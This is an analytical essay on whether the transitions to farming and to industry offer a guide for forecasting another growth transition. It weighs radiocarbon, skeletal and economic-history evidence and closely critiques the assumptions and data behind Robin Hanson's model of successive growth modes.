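Perhaps religions and ideologies matter because they caused the economic transitions. Max Weber gave the classic version of this argument in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save. They anxiously looked for signs that they were among the chosen, and found them in disciplined work at a worldly calling. Since their religion also discouraged luxury, they saved and reinvested what they earned. Weber thought this attitude helped modern capitalism develop, though he did not claim it was the only cause.

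Germany is a good place to test the idea because Protestant and Catholic areas lay side by side for centuries. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), compared 452 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century and found that Protestant counties were more prosperous. To address the possibility that richer places might have been readier to become Protestant, they used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught. The Reformation spread outwards from there, so nearby counties were more likely to be Protestant for reasons that, they argued, were unrelated to their wealth. The Protestant advantage remained, but differences in literacy could account for most of it. Luther had wanted every Christian to read the Bible, and the schooling this required was also useful in business.

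In *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015), Davide Cantoni followed the populations of 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. His estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect, and an estimate using distance from Wittenberg was similar. Both studies can be right, since one measures prosperity at the end of the period and the other measures city growth over six centuries. A literate county may have had higher incomes even if its towns grew no faster. Either way, the effect looks far too small to have started the Industrial Revolution, and Catholic Belgium was among the first countries to follow Britain into it. However, these comparisons would miss any benefit of the Reformation that reached Catholics and Protestants equally.

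In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr puts the decisive change later and among fewer people. In the two centuries before 1700, he argues, European thinkers came to believe that they could understand nature and use what they learned to improve ordinary life. They wrote to one another across borders, and because Europe had many rival states, thinkers persecuted in one could move to another. Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. Earlier bursts of invention faded because craftsmen didn't know why their methods worked and so ran out of improvements. After 1750 each kind of knowledge increasingly helped advance the other, which kept growth going.

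In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010), Deirdre McCloskey argues that innovation surged because first the Dutch and then the British began to treat merchants and inventors with respect. She argues largely by elimination. Trade, investment and better property laws had existed elsewhere without the same result, and she thinks their effects were too small to explain a rise in income per person of at least sixteenfold. The arithmetic supports her on this second point, since a sixteenfold rise would take about 29 successive reforms that each raised income by 10%.

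But an argument by elimination works only if it considers every plausible alternative. Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that inventing machines to replace workers was profitable in Britain, but not elsewhere, because Britain had high wages and cheap coal. Respect for merchants may also have followed their success instead of causing it. Mokyr's account seems stronger than McCloskey's because it explains how growth could be sustained, although several inventors of the early textile machines had little to do with science. All of these explanations are hard to rule out because there is only one original Industrial Revolution to study.

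The French archaeologist Jacques Cauvin argued that new religious symbols appeared in the Middle East before agriculture, and that people had to change how they saw nature before they would try to control it. Göbekli Tepe in Turkey gives his argument some support, because hunter-gatherers raised huge carved pillars there from about 9500 BC. But a change of religion in the Middle East can't explain why farming also began independently in China and the Americas.

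### Epochal in belief, epochal in growth

A change can be epochal in belief, meaning that it alters what a large share of humanity believes and how people are governed, or epochal in growth, meaning that it permanently raises the growth rate of the whole economy. The world religions and communism were epochal only in belief. The Enlightenment may have been epochal in both senses, but if Mokyr is right, it was the early part of the Industrial Revolution, so listing it separately would count the same transition twice.

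Adding the world religions, the Reformation, the Enlightenment and communism to farming and industry gives a list of six events, four of them in roughly the last 500 years, which makes another transition look more likely. But farming and industry are useful precedents because they sped up growth, and most of the added events did not. A forecaster can't use all six events to estimate how often transitions happen and then assume the next one will affect growth as farming and industry did. The longer list supports only the prediction that something will again change how a great many people think and live, which could happen while the world economy keeps growing at 3% a year.

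Such a change could still matter as much as another industrial revolution. Karnofsky allows for this in his definition of transformative AI, which includes the example of advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that used them to make itself permanent could alter life for everyone under it for centuries, possibly without any unusual change in economic growth.

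## How abrupt were the turns to farming and industry?

Farming and industry stay on the list because total output or population seems to have grown much faster after each. Most versions of the argument treat them as events with a date, a speed and a size. To judge whether a similar change could begin and spread within fifty years, a forecaster needs to know how sudden these two were and whether the growth figures are good enough to tell.

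### Many slow beginnings

In a 2014 review, the archaeologist Greger Larson and his colleagues counted at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, including the Middle East, China, Mexico and eastern North America. Domestication began more than 5,000 years earlier in the first of these regions than in the last.

Domestication was also slow within a single region. Wild wheat drops its grains when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds them until someone threshes it, so archaeologists can follow the change in the remains of ancient ears. In 2006, Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined ancient wheat from Syria and Turkey and found that the domesticated form took more than a thousand years to become established. By contrast, Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies had calculated in 1990 that early farmers could have produced it unintentionally within about two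 centuries if they harvested in the right way. People in what is now Israel were gathering wild cereals some 23,000 years ago, more than 10,000 years before anyone farmed them.

Farming was well established in the Middle East by 8500 BC and then spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates farming's arrival in the central Mediterranean to about 8,100 years ago, and *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* puts its arrival in Scandinavia about 2,000 years later.

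In any one place the change could be much faster. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, population growth shifted about a century after the first evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. Population growth could also come before farming. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes work by Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel, who used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to trace population in North America. In the east of the continent, the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago, so crowding may have pushed them into farming.

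Unconnected peoples all started farming within a few thousand years of each other, after hundreds of thousands of years of foraging. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed a common cause in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001). The last ice age was dry, the air held little of the carbon dioxide that plants need, and the climate swung so sharply that a crop suited to one generation might fail the next. The Holocene, the warm and stable period that began nearly 12,000 years ago, removed these obstacles. Once farming was possible, they argued, competition made farming hard to avoid in the long run, because farmers could outnumber neighbours who only foraged.

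This explains the rough coincidence in timing well, but climate can't be the whole explanation, because the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, brought no farming. If Richerson and colleagues are right, the turn to farming depended on an outside event, which makes it a weaker precedent for Hanson's suggestion that an economy sets off a transition by growing past some threshold.

### Did farming speed up population growth?

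Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a French specialist in ancient populations, used skeletons from cemeteries to study how quickly birth rates rose when people took up farming. When a population has a high birth rate, more of the people it buries are young. Around the time people took up farming, the proportion of young skeletons rose by 20 to 30% within 500 to 700 years. The same rise occurred in the Americas, thousands of years later than in Europe. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), he estimates that women came to have about two more births each.

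But growth also depends on deaths, and the cemeteries don't show how death rates changed. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) calculate that if people died at the same ages as recent hunter-gatherers do, women needed an average of 4.11 births each to keep the population growing at 0.04% a year. An average of only 4.15 would have doubled that rate. Two extra births per woman with no extra deaths would have raised growth to about 1.6% a year, assuming generations of 25 years, and multiplied the population some three thousandfold in five centuries. The population grew nowhere near that fast, so deaths must soon have risen almost as much as births.

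Zahid and colleagues estimated growth from radiocarbon dates instead. They assumed that more people leave more charcoal, bone and other material that archaeologists can date. Because the amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied, each sample gives a spread of possible calendar years. Researchers add up these spreads for thousands of samples to get a curve that should rise and fall with population. They then correct the curve because older remains are less likely to survive.

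Zahid and colleagues used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where everyone foraged, and found that population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Existing estimates for European societies that were farming or starting to farm gave much the same rate, as did estimates for Australia and for North America as a whole. The researchers concluded that the global climate or human biology, rather than how people got their food, set the long-run pace of growth. Bettinger, who proposed the climate hypothesis with two colleagues, welcomed the result in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

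If they are right, farming did not start a faster growth mode, and one of the two main transitions drops off the list. But there are several reasons for caution.

The correction for decay matters least. Zahid and colleagues use a formula in which material from 13,000 years ago is less than half as likely to have survived as material from 6,000 years ago. Without the correction, their estimated growth rate would rise from 0.041% to about 0.053%, which is still very slow.

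A bigger problem is that the curve may show only average growth over long periods, and miss shorter booms and crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, note that most of the foraging peoples studied by anthropologists grew by 1 to 2% a year. Even 100 people growing at such rates would become billions within about 2,000 years, so this growth must have alternated with crashes. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show this pattern, with growth of 1 to 3% a year interrupted by war and hunger. To test whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such swings, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built the usual curve. The curve showed the long-term average but not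 the booms and crashes.

They argue that this average depends on how much food the environment provides, and that forager populations can't keep growing for long unless it provides more. If so, forager and farming populations could show the same slow growth for different reasons. People in Wyoming and Colorado were also settling a continent that humans had reached only a few thousand years earlier. The curve there levels off after 6,000 years ago and then falls. Zahid and colleagues say that emigration might explain this, and that the rest of North America shows no such decline.

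The amount of remains each person leaves can also change when people change how they live. A farming village may leave more charcoal per person than a foraging camp. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection in a discussion of Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a study of early growth data. Ben Garfinkel replied that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were close to useless for deciding whether growth came in jumps.

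In Europe, though, radiocarbon dates and cemeteries both point to a population surge. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares the two kinds of evidence and finds that farming brought major population growth, followed in many regions by collapse. This helps reconcile Bocquet-Appel's findings with those of Zahid and colleagues, because a boom that lasts a few centuries and ends in a crash barely affects the average growth rate over several thousand years.

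Farming probably greatly raised the number of people the land could support and caused rapid growth wherever it arrived, but nobody has shown how much it raised the long-run growth rate. Growth must have accelerated at some point. If the population had always grown at 0.04% a year and reached a billion in 1800, there would have been only a handful of people 50,000 years ago. The acceleration may have come with the warmer climate, with farming or with both.

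### Britain's gradual take-off

The Industrial Revolution is far better documented, and it looks less sudden the more closely economists have studied the records. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British income per person grew by about 0.5% a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 1.6% from 1800 to 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued in the 1980s that growth was slower, and defended that view together in 1992. Crafts put it at only about 0.2% a year in the first period and 0.5% in the second. Earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but started as a small part of the economy.

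Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages hide how radically life changed in the industrial regions, and that the statistics miss much of the work done by women and children. Their objections are a good reason to keep calling industrialization a revolution. But the argument from past transitions is about the growth of whole economies, and Crafts and Harley have mostly been proved right about that.

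*British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues, reconstructs output from records of farming, industry and services. They estimate that income per person, in 1990 dollars, was about $1,100 in both 1400 and 1650, then rose to about $1,560 in 1700, $2,080 in 1800 and $3,000 in 1850. Growth was therefore about 0.7% a year in the late seventeenth century, 0.3% in the eighteenth and 0.7% in the early nineteenth.

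So income per person had already grown at its early industrial pace in the late seventeenth century, long before steam-powered factories. But population hardly grew then, whereas it grew by about 1.4% a year between 1800 and 1850. Total output, the measure the argument relies on, therefore grew about three times as fast in the later period.

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated when productivity began to rise in England. Wages alone are a poor guide because plagues raised them by making workers scarce, so the economists used a model that separates this effect from productivity gains. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. If this is right, sustained growth began in a mostly agricultural country, and the Industrial Revolution sped it up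 two centuries later.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, get a much later date by a different route. In their model, an economy at first produces everything with a technology limited by land, which they identify with farming. At some point a second technology that doesn't need land becomes worth using, and from then on the share of workers in farming falls at a constant rate. If h is that share in year t and g is the rate at which it falls, the transition began in year

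t* = t + ln(h)/g

Suppose 2% of a country's workers farmed in 1990 and that share had been falling by 2.2% a year. Extending the decline back to a share of 100% puts the start of the transition about 178 years earlier, in 1812, since ln(0.02) is about −3.9. The same method, applied to real data from after the Second World War, gives start dates of 1812 in the United Kingdom, 1875 in the United States and 1965 in India. Growth in income per person was higher after these dates in the United Kingdom and the United States, and it rose gradually, as the model predicts.

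The British date can't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that everyone farmed until the transition began, but only about a third of British workers were farming in 1812. The model is more useful for comparing when countries began the transition. By its dates, Britain and India began 153 years apart.

Estimates for the rest of Europe have also changed. Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that European income per person in 1500 was probably above $1,000, not the $771 that Angus Maddison proposed. If so, Europe grew faster before 1500 than Maddison thought, and more slowly between 1500 and 1800. This makes the rise from medieval poverty look more gradual, but it makes the contrast between the nineteenth century and the three before it look sharper.

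### How the million-year series are made

Economists who compare farming with industry need figures for the whole world, and these are much worse than the British ones. For the period before 10,000 BC, many of them use estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey multiplied a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. For 300,000 BC he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres, which gives about a million people. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC.

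Hanson dismissed these numbers as old speculations and used half a million people for the period from 1 million to 500,000 BC, following a 1984 calculation by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. But Roodman noticed that Weiss's own assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss replied that he supposed the paper contained an error. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people half a million years ago than when farming began. The eightyfold acceleration that seems to accompany farming depends on the half-million figure, so it deserves very little trust.

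For later dates, the main source is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. They joked that they hadn't pulled their figures out of the sky, or at least not often. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how they seem to have made their estimates:

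- They started from the first census and worked backwards, often by choosing a round number for growth. They have Austria gaining exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.
- They gave places they thought similar the same growth rate. For 35% of countries, the growth between AD 1 and 1000 is identical.
- They inferred population from the kind of economy they believed a place had.
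- They preferred figures that fitted a smooth curve. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it suited the exponential rise that they said everyone agreed on.

The last habit is the most serious problem here, because nobody can use these figures to discover how growth changed in antiquity if McEvedy and Jones chose them to match a belief about how it changed. They also had very little evidence. For Burma, they give populations back to 400 BC but cite nothing earlier than a count of houses in 1783. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, adds that they based their estimate of world population before 10,000 BC partly on the density of modern gorillas.

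The economist Michael Kremer combined Deevey's figures with those of McEvedy and Jones in a 1993 paper that many later writers have used. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which cover most of the farming era, and as far as he could tell, they all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Other sources offer little independent support. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is because researchers copied and adjusted one another's work. Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. According to Newberry, HYDE, a database many researchers now prefer, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones's atlas for the period before the twentieth century.

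DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, which Equitable Growth reprinted in 2014, uses population to estimate early output. DeLong compared Kremer's population figures with Maddison's estimates of income per person. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. Lacking data for earlier times, DeLong assumed that the same relationship held, which he cheerfully describes as making data up "out of thin air", and used it to calculate incomes back to 1 million BC. Under this rule, if population growth rose from 0.02% to 0.07% a year, income per person rose by about $58.

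DeLong's early output figures are thus calculated from population figures, so they can't serve as a second source of evidence. Roodman also doubts that a relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions can describe the millennia when it was still under them. The method's results matched poorly with the early estimates Maddison later published. Between AD 1 and 1000, DeLong has income per person rising from $404 to $494, while Maddison has it falling slightly, from $467 to $453.

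DeLong's allowance for new goods makes the turn to industry look more abrupt. He reckoned that three-quarters of modern spending goes on things that didn't exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth in income per person since then by four. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Some allowance is reasonable, since no income in 1800 could buy antibiotics. But DeLong makes no allowance for new goods invented before 1800, so part of the jump in his preferred series comes from where he starts the adjustment. He also publishes a version without the adjustment.

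### Which growth rates can be trusted

The researchers who maintain HYDE put the uncertainty in world population at about 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters by changing only the AD 1 figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
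|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 255 million (50% higher) | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 0.04% | 0.02% |

We can't tell whether growth was accelerating before 1500, because nobody knows the population in AD 1. Depending on that number, growth during the farming era could have sped up more than sixfold or slowed by almost half.

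The modern rise remains clear under the same test. Kremer's series has 720 million people in 1750, and DeLong gives 1.8 billion for 1900, which implies growth of 0.6% a year. Even if the true population was 25% higher in 1750 and 5% lower in 1900, it would still have grown by 0.4% a year, about ten times the average for the farming era. Income per person also rose, so output grew faster than population.

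The shape of the rise is less certain. Garfinkel is confident that growth was much faster between 1500 and 1800 than in the centuries before, but notes that population figures for most of the world were still guesses. Some of that early growth probably came from maize and potatoes, which Europeans brought back from the Americas. Coal mattered little before the nineteenth century.

The modern increase in growth is well established, but it took at least two centuries in the country that led it and much longer to reach the rest of the world. Farming eventually allowed far more people to live, but it took thousands of years to develop and spread. The growth rates before and after it are too uncertain to show how much growth increased, or even that farming caused the increase.

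## What would follow if the next transition resembled the last two?

Robin Hanson asked what the uncertain long-run series would imply if history repeated itself. Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster growth mode could follow industry. Hanson revised the paper several times between 1998 and 2000, and the figures below come from the web version of 3 May 2000. They broadly agree with the abstract of his December 2000 version, in which each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred.

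### Adding the eras together

Hanson used DeLong's preferred estimates of world output from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier times he had only Weiss's half-million figure, which he placed at 750,000 BC, and an estimate of 10,000 people in about 2 million BC. Together these gave him 54 data points.

The simplest way to describe a series of growth modes is to treat each as a separate economy and add them up. Suppose a hunting economy of size 1,000,000 doubles every 200,000 years, and a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 1,000 years. After 7,000 years, farming is still only about an eighth the size of hunting, and total growth has been very slow. Three thousand years later the two are equal, and from then on the total grows at nearly the farming rate. A sum of exponentials can therefore change its growth rate fairly suddenly even though each part grows at a constant rate.

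Three such terms were a visibly poor fit to the data, so Hanson used four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term is hard to interpret, and he thought it was there only because the transition to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

He therefore tried a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

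C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a sets how they combine. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, C equals the larger mode, and the economy switches at once. As a falls towards 0, the switch takes longer, because the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by xᵃ and yᵃ, and a small power keeps those weights close together for a long time. Hanson reads a high power as a sign that the modes were substitutes, as when farmers and hunters competed for land. He takes a low power to suggest that they helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

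| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | 16 (of brain size) | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

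On these figures, the weight on farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or less than three doublings of the farming economy. The same shift to industry took about 430 years, or 68 doublings at industry's final rate. Hanson therefore calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth. His result is compatible with the slow beginnings that archaeologists have found, since 2,400 years is short only compared with how slowly farming economies grew.

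### A doubling time measured in weeks

Hanson based his forecast of the next transition on two quantities: how many times faster each new mode grows than the one before it, and how many times output doubles before another mode takes over. He assumed that the values of each quantity are random draws from a fixed distribution, so past values are samples of what could come next. Counting doublings instead of years makes sense if new modes become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or if a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one.

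The speed forecast takes one division. Industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks.

- If the next speed-up matches the one from hunting to farming, 329/246 gives 1.3 weeks.
- If it matches the one from farming to industry, 329/144 gives 2.3 weeks.
- If it matches the one from brain growth to hunting, 329/152 gives 2.2 weeks. Hanson has 2.1, presumably because he used unrounded figures.

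He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow nearly seven millionfold in a year.

Most of the forecast's precision comes from the choice of formula. In the four-term sum, the speed-ups were roughly 267, 148, 15 and 4 times. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by these gives a new doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. At the slow end, the world economy would grow by about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling in a fortnight. The two models have the same number of free parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, which Hanson prefers. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, when he first announced the idea to a mailing list in June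 1998. That wider range seems a fairer summary of what we can learn from the method.

The industrial doubling time also enters the calculation twice, since it is both the starting point and part of the last speed-up. Call it T, in years. If the next speed-up equals the last one, the next doubling time is

T × (T/909) = T²/909

With T at 6.3 years, this gives 2.3 weeks. With the 15 years that Hanson observed, it gives three months, and with today's 23 years, seven months. Any of these would be a drastic change, but seven months is thirteen times as long as 2.3 weeks.

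### Arrival dates

In the CES model, output had doubled 9.2 times under industry by 2000, compared with 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 under farming. At about 15 years per doubling, industry passed farming's total around 1976 and hunting's around 1996. If the industrial mode lasted only as many doublings as either of them, it should already have ended. Only the 16 doublings of brain size put the next transition in the future, in 2072.

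Hanson also tried counting a mode's own doublings from the date when it begins to dominate, which for industry is 2020. If industry goes through as many doublings as farming did, about 7.5, at 6.3 years each, the next transition would come about 47 years later, in 2067. The table also includes the dates from the four-term sum.

| What is counted | 58-year mode as the guide | Farming as the guide | Hunting as the guide | Brain growth as the guide |
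|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output, four-term sum | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of output, CES | | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| The mode's own doublings, CES | | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

These ten dates span 199 years, and three of them had passed before he wrote. The past dates show that the method can't date a transition to within a few decades, but they don't refute it, because a new draw can be larger than the earlier ones.

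They also depend on the fourfold allowance for new goods since 1800, which DeLong (1998) admits he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Multiplying by four adds two doublings. Without them, and with the rest of the fit unchanged, industry would have had only 7.2 doublings by 2000, fewer than either farming or hunting. So the next transition appears late because of this allowance.

### Would the method have worked before?

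Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth. The CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the start of industrial dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

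This tests whether the models can extend an era already well under way in 1900. A harder test is whether the same reasoning could have foreseen industry. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had Hanson's figures for brain growth, hunting and farming. Farming began to dominate in 4856 BC and doubled every 909 years. If it lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, the next transition would be due in about AD 3200. If it lasted for 16, as brain growth did, the date would be about AD 9700. Both dates are over a thousand years too late. The method would have predicted the new growth rate much better, giving doubling times of 3.7 and 6.0 years, compared with a fitted value of 6.3 and an observed one of about 15.

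The error in timing looks smaller when measured in doublings, since farming lasted 7.6 doublings instead of 8.9. A doubling now takes about 23 years instead of 909, so an error of 1.3 doublings today would shift the forecast by only about thirty years. But this holds only if doublings are the right unit, which is one of the assumptions being tested.

### The 2008 version

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article presented the argument with rounder numbers and without the CES formula. Output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and, so far, ten under industry. If the number is similar each time, he wrote, "we seem already overdue for another transition". He also used brain growth's sixteen doublings as a guide, and on that basis expected the next transition by around 2075. Growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so he predicted that after that transition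 the world economy would soon double every week to month.

The figures in the article don't quite fit together. It gives the current doubling time as about 15 years, which is three months when divided by 60 and three weeks when divided by 250. To get a range of a week to a month, one has to start with the six-year doubling time of the 2000 paper, but in that paper industry was 144 times faster than farming, not 60. The 2075 date doesn't quite fit either. Six more doublings would take until 2098 at 15 years each, and until about 2146 at 3% annual growth. For them to finish by 2075, growth has to accelerate before the transition begins.

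The article is clearer about how sudden the change might be. Each earlier transition took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The switch to farming took a few millennia, when the doubling time had been a quarter of a million years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries, when it had been 900 years. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal. It might then grow a millionfold in the next two years. In the 2000 paper's example, a transition starts in 2041 by raising that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value, which would turn 3% growth into about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the preceding two million years.

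On this account, growth statistics would give almost no warning. Hanson suggests looking for the new mode while it is still a small part of the old economy, since it should already be growing at roughly its final rate. He proposes science as the early sign of industry. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But a sector that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow from $1 million to $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, in about fourteen months. If the forecast is right, failing to find such a sector today is very weak evidence about the decades ahead.

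### Eight parameters and 54 data points

The three exponentials each need a growth rate and a starting level, and the two CES powers bring the total to eight free parameters. The 54 data points are neither accurate nor independent, and eight parameters would be a modest number only if they were both. Only two of the points are older than 10,000 BC, so a handful of guesses determines the whole hunting era, and one of them is the half-million figure that its author later supposed was an error. The main source for the farming era preferred population figures that lay on an exponential curve, so the steady exponential growth Hanson finds there may partly reflect that preference. He admits in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

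The size of the prehistoric population matters less than one might expect. If there were 100,000 people in 2 million BC instead of 10,000, hunting's doubling time would rise to about 375,000 years, and the fastest forecast would change from 1.3 weeks to 0.8. It would matter more if there was no steady hunting mode, because one of the two economic speed-ups would then have no clear meaning. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), avoids this problem by starting its series in 10,000 BC. Hanson can't do this, because without hunting he has only one economic transition to extrapolate from.

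He compared his models with a single hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. The comparison favours separate modes, although the hyperbola has far fewer parameters to adjust.

### An industrial era that begins in 2020

The CES model has industry overtaking farming only in 2020, two centuries after factories appeared. In a mailing-list exchange of March 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the programmer Hal Finney told Hanson he had at first taken the date in the draft for a typo. The late date follows from the very low CES power, a. When the two modes are equal and a is 0.094, the formula makes the whole economy 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times as large as either part. Nearly all output then comes from the way the modes combine, so it is hard to say what "dominance" means. Hanson notes that much of the non-farming economy would have to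 count as part of the old mode.

The odd date leads to a prediction that we can now check. When the modes are equal, the economy grows at only about half of industry's final rate, so growth should still be rising. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* described the world as slowly approaching a "real industry doubling time" of about six years. The fitted values imply that growth should have been about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026, on its way to 11%. World output has instead kept growing at about 3%. Adding 0.7 percentage points for new goods, as DeLong's series does, still leaves a wide gap. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

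This is the strongest evidence against the forecast of two weeks, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years that the world economy has never reached. The four-term sum's 15-year doubling time is closer to what has happened since, and that model gives a far wider range of speeds.

### Brains as an extra case

Hanson built the brain-growth mode from two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body volume raised to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. Adding the two rates gives

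1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

so the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times in 550 million years.

Brain growth supplies one of the three speed-ups in the CES forecast, and it is the only guide in the CES model that gives a future date when Hanson counts doublings of output. Yet brain size is a feature of animals, and there is no obvious way to convert it into economic output, as he acknowledges. The count of 16 doublings also depends on starting at the Cambrian explosion, when large numbers of animals first appear as fossils. An earlier or later start would change the forecast date for reasons unrelated to economies. In the 2008 article he calls it "very speculative" to identify such earlier eras and judge their relevance, and he mentions a possible further one defined by the growth of the universe. Brain growth may well have made human economies possible, but that isn't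 a good reason to expect industry to last for the same number of doublings.

### How long could such growth last?

Growth with a doubling time of weeks would soon meet physical limits. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled with output every 2.3 weeks, it would exceed all of that sunlight after about thirty weeks. Output can grow faster than energy use, especially if much of it is computation, but computation has limits too. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could improve by at most forty orders of magnitude, which would take 250 years at a doubling every two years. At a doubling every 2.3 weeks, the same improvement, about 133 doublings, would take less than six years.

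Hanson accepts most of this. He grants that no faster mode may be possible, and says it is hard to see in detail how the economy could grow so fast. The mechanisms he mentions are also slower than his model implies. Computer hardware was doubling every one to two years, and formal models of an economy in which computers replace most human labour gave doubling times of a year or so, or possibly much less. He answers incredulity by saying that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic. That is a reason not to dismiss the forecast out of hand, but the same argument could be made for any sufficiently wild prediction.

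His wording also became more careful. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that, on his assumptions, a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of December 2000 he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days. In 2008 he wrote that we would be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it also seemed foolish to ignore them.

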